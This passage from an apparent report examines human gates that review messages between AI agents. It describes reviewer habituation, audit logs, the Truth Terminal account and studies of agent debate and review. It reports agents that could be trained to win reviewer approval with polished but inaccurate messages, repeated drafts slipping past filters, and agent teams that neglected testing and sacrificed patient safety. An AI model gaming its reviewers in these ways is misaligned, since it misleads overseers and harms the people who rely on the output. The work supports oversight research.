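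The study has no direct measure of code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether reviewers missed more defects. Suppose the officer blocks 58 of the first 1,000 messages, eight of them harmful, and 30 of the next 1,000. The officer may still be stopping eight harmful messages while blocking 28 fewer good ones, which is an improvement. But the 30 blocked messages could also be four harmful ones and 26 good ones, and the approval rate would be the same. Habituation is a plausible explanation for the rise in approvals in the GitHub data, and perhaps the more likely one, but justified trust could account for a good part of it.

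The speed of any decline at a dialogue gate is even less certain. The median reviewer in the study did 17 reviews over weeks or months, whereas an officer would review that many messages in about a quarter of a 71-message run. Messages are also shorter to read than code changes, but they usually come without automatic tests to help the officer judge them.

### How to measure a gate

The only sure way to tell habituation from justified trust is to know which messages were harmful. Changes in the gate's log are cheaper to track but, like the signs of overload in the previous section, ambiguous. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes several warning signs, which fit a dialogue gate like this:

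| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per message | Reviews get shorter while approvals stay level, or complex messages take no longer than simple ones | The officer knows the subject better |
| Override rate | The officer disagrees with the agents less often, especially as the work gets harder | The agents have improved |
| Requests for evidence | The officer stops opening sources when more is at stake | Messages now quote the source in full |
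| Agents' style | Messages become smoother and more confident as the officer tires | The developer has changed the model |

The paper doesn't test these proposals. The experiments give some support to timing reviews, since participants who caught defects took nearly twice as long as those who didn't. But the program has to time the review itself, not the wait before it. In the GitHub data, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments fell, probably because changes waited longer in a queue. Counting clicks and keystrokes would be worse. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who caught a defect spent more of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking.

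Planted errors measure the hit rate, but a small number of them gives only a rough estimate. If the officer catches 16 of 20, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, the council would need about 80 planted errors before the fall and another 80 after. If one message in 50 contains a planted error, that takes 4,000 messages in each period. A small team can therefore detect a collapse in scrutiny but not a gradual decline.

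Planting errors also changes the performance it is meant to measure. Twenty planted errors among 1,000 messages raise the share of harmful messages from 1% to about 3%, and an officer who knows about them will probably read more carefully. The extra care is useful, but the measured rate then applies only while the planting continues.

In a blind second review, another person judges some of the same messages without seeing the officer's decisions. In the example of 1,000 messages, a random sample of 100 admitted messages would have only a one in five chance of including at least one of the two misses. But rereading all 58 blocked messages takes little time and gives a good estimate of the false alarms. So a council with limited time should use planted errors to look for misses and a second reader to look for false alarms. The second reader may also have a different idea of what is harmful,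 which the council would want to know.

Reviewers should get their test results quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% in those tasks to 51.4% in the next three. Practice may explain some of the rise. Participants checked about as often as before, but more of them recognised the defect. Their confidence hardly changed, so asking reviewers how sure they feel cannot replace testing them.

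*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals. However, all this measurement is also workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge staff. Setting a target would make the numbers even less reliable. An officer who has to keep the override rate above 5% can do so by blocking harmless messages, and one who has to spend 30 seconds on each message can leave it open on the screen without reading it.

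## How gating changes what agents say

A gate may also change what agents write. When the officer blocks or edits a message, the other agents read something different before their next turn. When the officer gives a reason for a refusal, the writer can use that reason when it writes again. And if a developer trains the agents on the officer's past decisions, they write differently even in conversations that no one reviews.

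None of the experiments here had a person review messages between agents and then measured what the agents wrote next. In most, either a language model reviewed the messages or nobody did. The evidence on training comes from Community Notes, where a crowd, rather than a single person, rates AI-written notes.

### Discussion can help or harm

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that discussion often makes agents less accurate, which suggests that blocking a message is not always a loss. They put small models in groups of three and asked them questions with known answers. Each agent first answered alone, then twice read the others' answers and reasons and updated its own. The researchers compared the majority vote before and after the discussion.

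On common-sense questions, accuracy fell in all ten groups after the agents talked, with drops ranging from 0.8 to 8 percentage points. Across all three tests, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 combinations of group and test, though many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The largest fall was from 40% to 28%, on general-knowledge questions, in a group of one Llama model and two weaker Mistral models. Agents switched from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right, and were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling the agents that only correct answers would earn a payoff didn't reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases increased them.

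Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, got the opposite result with logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and some may do either. The agents had to work out which was which. They discussed one character at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion. The share of puzzles the group solved rose from 17% to 69% for puzzles with four characters, and from 3% to 36% for those with eight. A stronger model broke ties, but individual agents improved a lot too. Some of the gain may come from going through the puzzle again step by step, which an agent could do alone.

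The type of question may explain much of the difference. An agent can check an argument about a puzzle against the characters' statements, but it has little to check a common-sense answer against. The bus figure is also hard to check, so if the officer lets three agents debate it without the trial's table, they may well come to agree more without becoming more accurate.

### When a block removes the correct minority

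In the same puzzle study, groups rarely recovered from a shared mistake. Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time, while those that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves in 34.4% of cases with the best model and 3.6% with the weakest. Of all the changes that Wu, Li and Li tracked, these corrections had the strongest link with the final score, and the link was stronger on harder puzzles.

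Suppose the critic alone objects to something, and the officer can't check who is right. Let q be the chance that the critic is right, a the chance that a wrong majority then corrects itself, and b the chance that a correct majority is led astray. Admitting the objection should help if

qa > (1 − q)b, which means q > b / (a + b)

If b is 3% and a is 34.4%, the objection is worth admitting when it has more than about an 8% chance of being right. If a is 3.6%, the threshold is about 45%. These thresholds are rough because the study's rates describe single agents, some of which probably changed their minds for reasons other than a dissenter's argument. But they suggest that an officer with capable agents should admit most lone objections, including ones that are probably wrong. The decision matters less with weak agents because they seldom change their minds in either direction.

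A block protects the group when the officer has a reason that doesn't depend on how many agents agree. An officer who has seen that the 40% belongs to the fuel row can safely stop the researcher's sentence. Repetition is also a good reason to block a message. If the drafter and the critic only restate the researcher's figure, blocking their messages removes no argument and makes the claim look less like a consensus. The most dangerous reason to block a message is that it contradicts every other agent, because a correct minority view does that too.

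The officer can also hold messages so that agents form their views independently. In both experiments, the agents gave their first answers before reading anyone else's. In an ordinary group chat, the second agent has already read the first agent's answer when it writes its own. A gate could hold each agent's first message until all of them have written one, then release them together. The researcher's misreading would still reach the others, but only after the critic had written its own view of the costs.

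Shortening a message can also remove information the group needs. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) describes agents that could cut a speaker off once they had heard enough. In a guessing game, a small Llama model that was only prompted on when to interrupt did so too early. Its success rate fell from 74% to 50%, and the conversations grew from 346 to 461 tokens because the players needed more rounds. After the model was trained on when to interrupt, its success rate returned to 74% and the conversations shrank to 262 tokens. The listener cut the message short in this study, but an officer who trims a long message to save time could also remove too much.

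### Tone changes more easily than positions

An officer may want the agents to argue more, or less. Qian (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* that instructions about tone greatly affect what agents write but have little effect on the answers they choose. Groups of two or three recent models debated 50 survey questions that have no correct answer, such as whether university matters more for a boy than for a girl. At each turn, the program told the agent to be friendly or hostile, or gave no instruction about tone. It also recorded the agent's current answer without showing it to the others.

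With friendly instructions, agents reported strong agreement with the message they were answering in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group, compared with 10% to 19% with hostile instructions. But agents debating in pairs changed their chosen answer in only about 5% of turns. Over a whole debate, agents in every type of group kept their first answer in more than 92% of comparisons.

Qian then privately instructed one agent in each of 300 exchanges to oppose the other's main conclusion. The share of recipients that replied with strong agreement fell from 50% to 6.3%. But only 7.7% of recipients changed their answer, compared with 6.4% without the instruction, a difference of about four exchanges that could easily be chance. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, kept its conclusion but endorsed its reasoning less strongly, rating its own earlier statement 5.5 out of 7 after forced opposition and 6.3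 after an ordinary reply.

Qian argues that agents with the same prompt and general knowledge rarely have anything new to tell each other. In one debate, an agent did change its answer, because its partner pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question. Qian therefore recommends giving agents different information or tools, though the study didn't test this. For the bus report, telling the critic to be tougher would probably make the thread more argumentative and leave the 40% figure unchanged, while letting the critic read the trial would give it a chance to find the error.

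These agents seem much less likely to change their answers than those in the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, where agents changed answers often enough to lower a group's accuracy by up to 12 points. Wynn and colleagues used weaker models and questions with right answers, and their prompt asked each agent for an updated answer. The two studies can't show which of these differences matters. A developer who wants to know how easily a particular team's agents change their answers has to test that team, preferably by recording each agent's answer separately from its messages.

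How someone runs a discussion may still affect its outcome. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had pairs of agents with contrarian roles debate 100 topics from an online forum, with another model as moderator. When the moderator was a "consensus builder" rather than neutral, the agents' final statements were more alike, and fewer debates ended with the agents far apart. The agents' self-reported confidence barely changed. Reza concludes that the moderator influenced the outcome by structuring the conversation, without changing the agents' style of reasoning.

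That conclusion relies heavily on what small models report about themselves. The measure of agreement is also loose, because it compares the meaning of two texts numerically, and texts on the same topic can score as similar even if they disagree. On this scale, where 1 means identical, a separate set of 362 debates between more cooperative agents averaged 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. One debate that Reza presents as an example of polarisation still ended at 0.77.

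A moderator writes messages, while an officer at a gate mostly chooses among messages agents have written. If an officer admitted every conciliatory message and blocked most objections, the thread would show more agreement than the agents had reached. This could have an influence similar to a moderator's, though no one seems to have tested it.

### When the reviewer makes a good message worse

An officer who edits a message can introduce an error as well as remove one. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured both effects with small language models as reviewers. In one set of tasks, the reviewer saw seven policy options and two rules. The chosen option had to be acceptable to one protected participant and, among the options that were, the best for everyone overall. Ali gave the reviewer a proposal that was correct, broke the protection rule, or obeyed that rule but wasn't the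 best option.

Ali then applied each review in two ways. Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation always replaced the proposal. Under what Ali calls an evidence gate, the recommendation replaced the proposal only if the reviewer had correctly shown that the proposal broke the rule and that the replacement didn't. A program checked this evidence against the task's data.

With broad authority, both models turned 85 of 96 correct proposals into worse ones. The evidence gate left all 96 unchanged and repaired proposals that broke the rule just as well. But it never lets the reviewer improve a proposal that obeys the rule. This did little harm on the policy tasks but a lot on a second set of tasks, in which the reviewer chose between portfolios of public projects. The table gives the change in the share of best choices, in percentage points, when the evidence gate replaced broad authority.

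| Task and reviewer | Proposal was correct | Proposal broke the rule | Proposal obeyed the rule but wasn't best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen3-8B | +88.5 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Policy, Mistral Small | +88.5 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolios, Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolios, Mistral Small | +40.6 | 0 | −87.5 |

Which rule is better therefore depends on how good the proposals already are. Suppose no proposal breaks the rule and a share c of them are correct. For Qwen on the portfolio tasks, the evidence gate does better when 59.4c > 51.0(1 − c), that is, when c is above 46%. For Mistral on the same tasks, c has to be above 68%. On the policy tasks, the thresholds are only 2% for Qwen and 7% for Mistral.

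The reviewers might have changed correct proposals only because the form always called for a recommendation. Ali therefore ran a version in which they could retain, replace or escalate each proposal. Qwen now kept all 48 correct proposals, but also 19 of the 48 that broke the rule. Mistral still replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model escalated any of the 288 cases, so the option to escalate gave no protection against a reviewer that was wrong but showed no uncertainty.

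An officer with the bus trial open should do far better than these models, which often couldn't find the best option, so the figure of 85 out of 96 can't be used to estimate human error. But the trade-off between repairing bad messages and spoiling good ones also applies to people. As the agents improve, a larger share of an officer's edits will fall on messages that were already right. The council could require the officer to cite a line in the source before changing any figure, and to send other doubts back to the agent as questions. That would prevent some careless edits but leave some mediocre messages unchanged.

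### Silent blocks and explained refusals

Ali's evidence gate requires the reviewer to record what is wrong with a proposal and how to repair it. This record could also help the agent that wrote the proposal, but Ali didn't send it to that agent. None of the studies here compare blocking a message silently with blocking it and explaining why in otherwise identical conversations, so the evidence for giving reasons is mostly indirect.

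Silent blocking can fail in two ways, depending on whether the program keeps the blocked message in the writer's context. If it does, the writer may continue as though the others had read the message, and may also become more confident in the claim. In Qian's debates, Qwen3.8-27B assigned an average probability of 46% to the answer it would later hold when it had seen only the question, and 93% once its own stated answer was in the context. If the program deletes the message, the writer has the same material as before and could easily misread the table again.

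The wording of a reason matters because the agent uses it to decide what to change. "The 40% is in the fuel row, so recalculate the saving" tells the researcher which figure to recheck in the table. "This sounds overconfident" might only lead it to add "may" before the same wrong figure. The officer can also be wrong, and models tend to give too much weight to advice that contradicts them (see the earlier section on editing). A reason that points to a source at least lets the agent check the officer's claim.

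Collaborative Notes on X, described earlier, come closest to a live trial of refusal with reasons. The revised notes scored higher than the first drafts, but De and colleagues can't attribute the whole improvement to the raters' suggestions, because a second attempt without them might also have scored higher.

Automatic checks reject some of these drafts before anyone rates them, for reasons such as spam, odd style or low estimated accuracy. If a draft fails, the system tries again, up to ten times. Repeated attempts weaken any filter that makes mistakes. If a filter wrongly passes 5% of bad drafts and each attempt is independent, a writer that produces only bad drafts gets one through within ten attempts about 40% of the time. A person who has already rejected five versions may also give in and approve the sixth. The gate should therefore show the officer how many earlier versions of a message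 were rejected and why.

### Training agents to please the reviewer

Choosing among candidate messages, as described earlier, doesn't change the agent, but training it on those choices changes what it tends to write. A gate's log is convenient training data because admitted messages can serve as examples to imitate, and each edit pairs an original message with a version the reviewer preferred.

In their argument for AI-written Community Notes, Li and colleagues proposed a version of this for crowds, called reinforcement learning from community feedback. It would work like this:

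1. People with different viewpoints rate notes, as they already do.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict how various kinds of people would rate a new note.
3. A program combines the predicted ratings into an expected score, using the formula that decides which notes the public sees.
4. Training adjusts the writing model so that it produces notes with higher expected scores.

Under that formula, a writer can't score well by pleasing only one side. Miller and colleagues report that X already uses the community's feedback to train its own AI writer, and they credit AI writers with supporting 86% growth in the number of notes shown. That figure counts notes that raters approved of, and the training rewards the same approval, so the figure doesn't show whether the notes became more accurate.

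Messages that people approve can still be inaccurate. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to check 634 notes on health topics, all of which raters had judged helpful, against their sources. About 89% cited relevant evidence, but only 75% also represented it correctly. One note responded to a false claim about COVID-19 vaccines by citing a page on heart disease that didn't mention vaccines. Another 89 notes cited relevant sources but misrepresented them. Two experts who studied those 89 found unsupported claims, misread sources and overly broad conclusions.

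Wu, Fu and colleagues infer that raters often reward fluent writing over factual accuracy. This is plausible, but they didn't measure fluency. Raters may instead not have opened the links, and some may have known that a note was right even though its source was poor.

They also trained a small model to predict the raters' verdict from the post and the text of the note, without the links. On 1,000 new notes, its accuracy averaged 81% across the two verdicts, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't prove that raters ignored the sources, because accurate notes may read differently from inaccurate ones. But if a reward model can predict approval without the sources, training against it does little to encourage the writer to consult them.

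An invented example shows how training could make a gate's output worse while approval rises. Suppose 80% of the researcher's messages are accurate, and the officer admits them at these rates:

| | Accurate messages admitted | Wrong messages admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain style | 50% | 20% |
| Polished style | 80% | 70% |

The officer admits 44% of all messages when the researcher writes in the plain style. Eliminating every error without changing the style would raise that to 50%, while polishing the style and keeping every error would raise it to 78%. Training that rewards admission therefore favours polish, which doubles the share of admitted messages that are wrong, from 9% to 18%. Li and colleagues call this risk "helpfulness hacking" and expect it to grow as models get better at assembling convincing evidence for false claims.

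Li and colleagues also worry that AI writers will settle on one bland, inoffensive style, and suggest rewarding some notes for novelty. A similar problem may be harder to see in a team of agents. Suppose the officer finds the critic's objections tedious and usually blocks them. The log still contains the blocked objections, but if the critic is then trained on the officer's decisions, it might stop writing them. The log would then show a critic that rarely finds anything wrong.

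If the officer becomes less careful after many approvals, a model trained on the full log would also learn from messages the officer let through when tired. A safer dataset would include only messages that someone had checked against a source, and would leave out planted errors that the officer missed. Wu, Fu and colleagues similarly judge whether a note is helpful only after it passes a check for relevance and then one for correctness. At the council's gate, the officer could record "source checked" separately from "admitted", and the developer could reward only messages that have both.

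### Whether agents check less when others could do it

Agents in a team may leave a problem alone because fixing it seems to be another agent's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when people do it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model, and compared each team with a single agent that did the whole job.

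One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and the teams sacrificed patient safety more often. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

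To find out why, the researchers had a model read the transcripts. In most teams, every agent was less likely than one working alone to test the finished program on real data, notice the missed patients and try to fix the problem. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on this task, but the researchers only observed them and didn't assign them, so this doesn't show that they caused it. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, which could be due to chance.

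The researchers tried several ways to restore responsibility. The most successful included a safety lead, a coder whom the manager put in charge of the whole system's safety and allowed to change any file, whoever had written it. In another version, the manager first wrote a document setting out what safety required. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team across five Claude models, in percentage points.

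| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat for the team | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The lead alone helped the sepsis program a lot but barely helped the recommender, where the gain could be chance. Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable. The document seems to have worked differently from the lead, since it didn't make agents test more often. The researchers think it made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

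Some arrangements that sound similar didn't reliably help. Two that failed were telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety and requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager. The researchers also gated each piece of work, so that a coder couldn't finish until a reviewer had approved its code. The coder had to revise the code whenever the reviewer asked for changes. They tried separate reviewers, coders reviewing one another, and the manager as reviewer. Even instructing reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably close the gap.

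These reviewers were agents, and a person might have noticed what they missed. Still, the result suggests that when a gate passes messages one at a time, each piece can look acceptable to its reviewer while no one tests the whole. For the bus report, the council could make the critic responsible for every figure, let it open all the sources and correct any section, and give the team a short document on how to handle figures. This would take little effort, though the evidence for it comes from writing software and business proposals, and the results for proposals were weaker for some models.

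A human gate might make agents check less if they leave the checking to the officer, but none of these studies test this. Agents in the ordinary teams neglected the problem even though they had no reviewer to rely on. Srinivasan and colleagues left the teams with reviewers out of their statistical analysis of testing and fixing. An agent may not know that a gate exists unless its instructions mention one or it receives a refusal.

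A direct test would run the same agents on the same tasks and tell them in half the runs that a person will check every message before the others read it. The gate would admit every message in both halves, so only the expectation of review would differ. The researchers would count how often an agent opens the source before it states a figure. They would need about 170 figures in each half, each from a separate run, to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45%.

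## Records, and who answers for a gated conversation

Suppose the council buys the electric buses, and two years later the expected saving of £2 million a year has not appeared. An auditor wants to know who got the figure wrong. The shared conversation contains only what came out of the gate, so the auditor also needs a log of what went in and what the officer did with it.

The evidence here comes from guidance on agent systems, automatic fault-finding in teams without a gate, accounts of one AI on social media, and research on accidents and government algorithms. None of it comes from an inquiry into a gated team of agents.

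### One entry in the log

At step t, the gate receives a set of candidates C(t) and returns at most one message m(t). The thread can be rebuilt from the admitted messages, but C(t) can't be recovered from m(t), because many sets of candidates could have led to the same message. The log therefore has to store C(t) and m(t), along with the conditions under which the reviewer decided.

In this version of the example, the researcher reads the trial correctly and the officer introduces the mistake. The report has a section headed "Operating costs", and the officer changes one word in the researcher's message to match it. A full entry might look like this:

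| Field | Entry for message 14 |
|---|---|
| Writer | Researcher, second instance that day, with its model version and instructions |
| Candidate as produced | "In the trial, fuel costs fell by 40%." |
| Rejected alternative | "The trial reports lower costs, mainly for fuel." |
| What the reviewer saw | Both candidates and messages 11 to 13, without the trial's cost table |
| Act | Select, then edit |
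| Text admitted | "In the trial, operating costs fell by 40%." |
| Reason | "Match section heading" |
| Reviewer | The officer's name, from a personal login |
| Time | Arrived 15:42:10, opened 16:20:31, decided 16:20:40 |
| Queue | 22 other messages waiting |
| Recipients | Drafter and critic |
| Checkpoint | Saved state from just before delivery |

The entry needs all three timestamps to separate the 38-minute wait from the nine-second review. The program should also save a copy of what was on the screen, because a link may open a different version of the page two years later. Without any record, the auditor might assume the officer had the trial open.

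A list of recipients doesn't prove that the agents used the message. The orchestrator may have cut it from the drafter's context before the drafter's next turn, so the log should hold enough to rebuild the context at each turn. Reid and colleagues also suggest logging what each agent inferred from what it received. For the drafter, that might be "40% of the £5 million operating budget", which would show the auditor where the edit changed the calculation. An agent's own account is only a clue, though, because Anthropic's research has found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

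### What the admitted messages leave out

After reading message 14, the drafter calculates a saving of £2 million a year and a payback time of four years. The critic submits a candidate message asking whether the 40% covers only fuel, since it looks too large for all operating costs. The officer blocks the question and gives the reason "researcher has read the trial". The critic then objects that the calculation leaves out the chargers, and the officer lets this message through.

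| The auditor's question | Likely answer from admitted messages alone | Answer from the full log |
|---|---|---|
| Who introduced the wrong figure? | The researcher, by misreading the trial | The officer, by editing a correct message |
| Did any agent notice? | No, the critic discussed only the chargers | Yes, the critic asked, and the officer blocked the question |
| How carefully did the officer review message 14? | Unknown | For nine seconds, without the table, with 22 messages waiting |
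| What should the council change? | The researcher agent | The screen, the queue and the way the program labels edits |

If the auditor had only the thread, they would probably recommend replacing the researcher, the only participant that had read the trial and reported it correctly. The gate would stay as it was, and the same kind of edit could happen again.

Such a thread, like a selected transcript, can also make agents look better than they are. The council might then remove the gate that was producing the good record.

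### Keeping the log reliable

A log is also something that people may want to change after a failure. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework proposes tying every agent action to a cryptographic chain of evidence. A simple chain stores a short fingerprint with each entry, computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

h_k = Hash(h_{k−1}, e_k)

Here e_k is the k-th entry and h_k its fingerprint. If someone later changes the reason for the edit in message 14 from "match section heading" to "checked against trial", that entry's fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the council should regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the team, such as the auditor. The chain shows that nobody has altered an entry since then, but it can't show that the officer's original reason was true.

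Reid and colleagues describe cases in which an investigator finds the agent at fault but can't connect it to a responsible person, because several people share its credentials or because the agent serves several people and no one recorded whose task it was doing. They propose giving each running copy of an agent a lasting identity linked to a named owner. The same problem can arise with reviewers. If three officers share a login called "gate-review", no one can tell from the log which of them changed the word.

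Google's guidance on agent security warns that logs are a target because they may contain sensitive inputs. A gate's log is especially sensitive because it holds the messages that the reviewer blocked as private or harmful. The council could restrict access to the blocked text and still let the agents' owners see when and why the officer blocked a message.

A complete log can still be useless to the people who have to read it. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers finished jobs and asking them to reconstruct what happened, what evidence the agents used, and where someone could have intervened. The organisation then measures how accurate the answers were and how long they took. The council could try this on an ordinary week's log, long before anyone needs to find out who was responsible for a mistake.

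### Truth Terminal and its supervised posts

Truth Terminal, also called Terminal of Truths, shows how much can depend on records that the public doesn't have. Andy Ayrey, a designer and AI researcher, launched the account on X in June 2024. It ran on a version of Meta's Llama model that Ayrey had trained further, and it became known for posts that mixed crude jokes, poetry and an invented religion based on an old shock image. In July, the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. On 10 October, it promoted GOAT, a new cryptocurrency token whose total market value rose to more than $150 million within days.

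Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024), an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, reproduces the clearest first-hand statement about how the posts went out. In mid-July 2024, about a month after the first post, Ayrey wrote that "there's no unsupervised posting yet". In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an undated interview by Agnew that discusses the events of October, Ayrey described selecting branches, finding the salient parts and creating completions. Writers used Loom, the tool described earlier that offers several continuations of a text, in a similar way.

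These two statements show that a person supervised the posts in the account's first month, and that Ayrey chose among the model's continuations. They don't show how many posts Ayrey rejected, whether Ayrey edited any, or whether or when supervision ended. Ayrey has also described a program called World Interface that lets the bot open applications, browse the web and talk to other AIs, but a bot with these abilities could still need approval before it posts.

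Other accounts from the time disagree about the human's role. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, call the bot an autonomous chatbot that generates its content independently. A Community Note of 20 October, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024), describes the posts as "curated and posted by its human creator". ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000* reports that the bot wrote every post and its developer reviewed them before release. The last two accounts are second-hand, but they fit Ayrey's own statements better. "Independently" may be accurate about how the posts were worded, but it is misleading about how they reached the public if a person had to release them.

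The model probably wrote most of the words, and a reader who finds a post funny can fairly credit the model with the joke. The account's voice is harder to credit to the model alone. According to Ayrey, the training data, which included a distorted version of Ayrey's chats, was only about 500 megabytes but was enough for the model to pick up Ayrey's way of seeing the world. Ayrey then chose which branches to follow, and so had a lot of influence over the result, as an editor does when choosing every poem in an anthology.

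Authorship had practical consequences when the account promoted the GOAT token. Ayrey denied creating the token and said that Truth Terminal decided to promote it after someone tagged the account in a post about it. If the July arrangement still applied in October, a person also decided to let the endorsement out. One log entry would show whether a person approved the post, what the alternatives were and what the reviewer knew about the token. None of these sources includes such an entry, so a buyer who relied on the endorsement can't tell how much of it came from the model.

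Ayrey, speaking to Agnew, was unsure whether the agent was in the model, in its ideas or in the bot. That doubt is reasonable when asking what caused the account's success. It is much easier to establish who released a particular post, and a dated record could show this.

### Tracing a failure to one agent or step

Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why an investigator may fail to find the cause of a bad result. The record may be incomplete. It may be complete but too complicated for anyone to pick out the decisive step. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from several actions that were each reasonable. Better logs solve the first problem and help with the second, but they can't identify a decisive step if there wasn't one.

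Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. They collected failure logs from 127 agent systems, and people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. The decisive step is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. They tried giving a model the whole log at once, giving it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking it which half of the log contained the error.

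The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time. Reading the whole log worked better for finding the agent, while going step by step worked better for finding the step. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do considerably better. At this accuracy, the council could use such a tool for little more than deciding which messages to read first. Gaps in the log would also cause errors. If the program recorded message 14 under the researcher's name without noting the edit, even a perfect tool would wrongly name the researcher.

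Reid and colleagues cite two findings that suggest where to look first. In a study of a planner, an executor and a critic, a flawed plan in the first step was the strongest predictor of failure. Another study classed about a third of failures in multi-agent systems as coordination failures, such as withheld information or misunderstood messages. An investigator who looks only for the agent that wrote something false would miss many of these failures.

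A checkpoint lets the investigator test a suspected cause directly. The program rewinds the run to just before message 14, delivers the researcher's original wording, and repeats the rest of the job several times. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| What the investigator changes | Replays that still end with the £2 million figure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 of 10 |
| The researcher's original wording enters | 0 of 10 |
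| The edit stays, but the critic's question enters | 4 of 10 |

The rule of the earliest decisive step identifies the edit as the cause of the failure, but letting the critic's question through would also have prevented the failure in most replays. The rule is convenient because it gives one answer per failure, but it leaves out later chances to catch the mistake. A council that wants to prevent a repeat should care about both the edit and the decision to block the question, and perhaps more about the block, since some wrong edits will always get through.

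### The reviewer, the operator and the developer

The case for holding the officer responsible for the bus figure depends on whether the officer had the time and information to do better. Only the officer changed the word and blocked the question, and the officer could have held the message and looked up the trial. But the log shows that the officer had 22 messages waiting and no cost table on the screen.

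The operator chose those conditions, since the council's managers decided how many agents would run, how many officers would review them and how much time each officer had. Councillors and residents would also regard the report as the council's work, whoever reviewed it. *Human-in-the-loop output review*, from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, links this kind of review to the risk that people attribute an agent's misleading output to the organisation. The managers could reply that they never saw message 14 and that the officer could have asked for help, but that reply gets weaker the longer they were able to see the queue.

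The developer built a gate that kept the researcher's name on text the officer had written and let the officer change a figure without opening its source. A developer who sells the same tool to banks and hospitals can't be expected to know about bus trials, and the council may have switched off a feature that would have helped. But only the developer could decide what the log was able to record, and it also chose the default settings, which many customers never change.

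The agents can't share this responsibility because, as Reid and colleagues point out, an AI cannot be sanctioned or held answerable. They recommend that organisations decide in advance which person is accountable for each agent, for the process it carries out and for its safeguards. That way, the council knows who has to explain a failure even if no single mistake caused it.

#### The moral crumple zone

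Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame tends to fall on the person nearest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in a moral crumple zone the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misjudged the reactor's condition, and much of the blame fell on them. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. The operators and pilots made real mistakes, but designers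 and managers had shaped the conditions they worked in.

A gate could easily produce the same pattern. If the log contains only "approved by" and a name, every failure that passes the gate can be traced only to a reviewer. The fields for the screen, the timing and the queue let the officer show that other people's decisions mattered too. Managers may least want to record those fields, since they are evidence against the managers themselves.

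#### Green's objection, and the case for a name

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Green also argues that the policies make things worse, because the promise of human oversight helps governments justify algorithms they shouldn't use and moves responsibility from the agency to front-line staff. A speaker in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

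Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before using it. The public could then review and reject that justification. Under this proposal, the council would have to plant misread figures to test whether its officers catch them under a normal workload, and publish the results before the gate goes into service.

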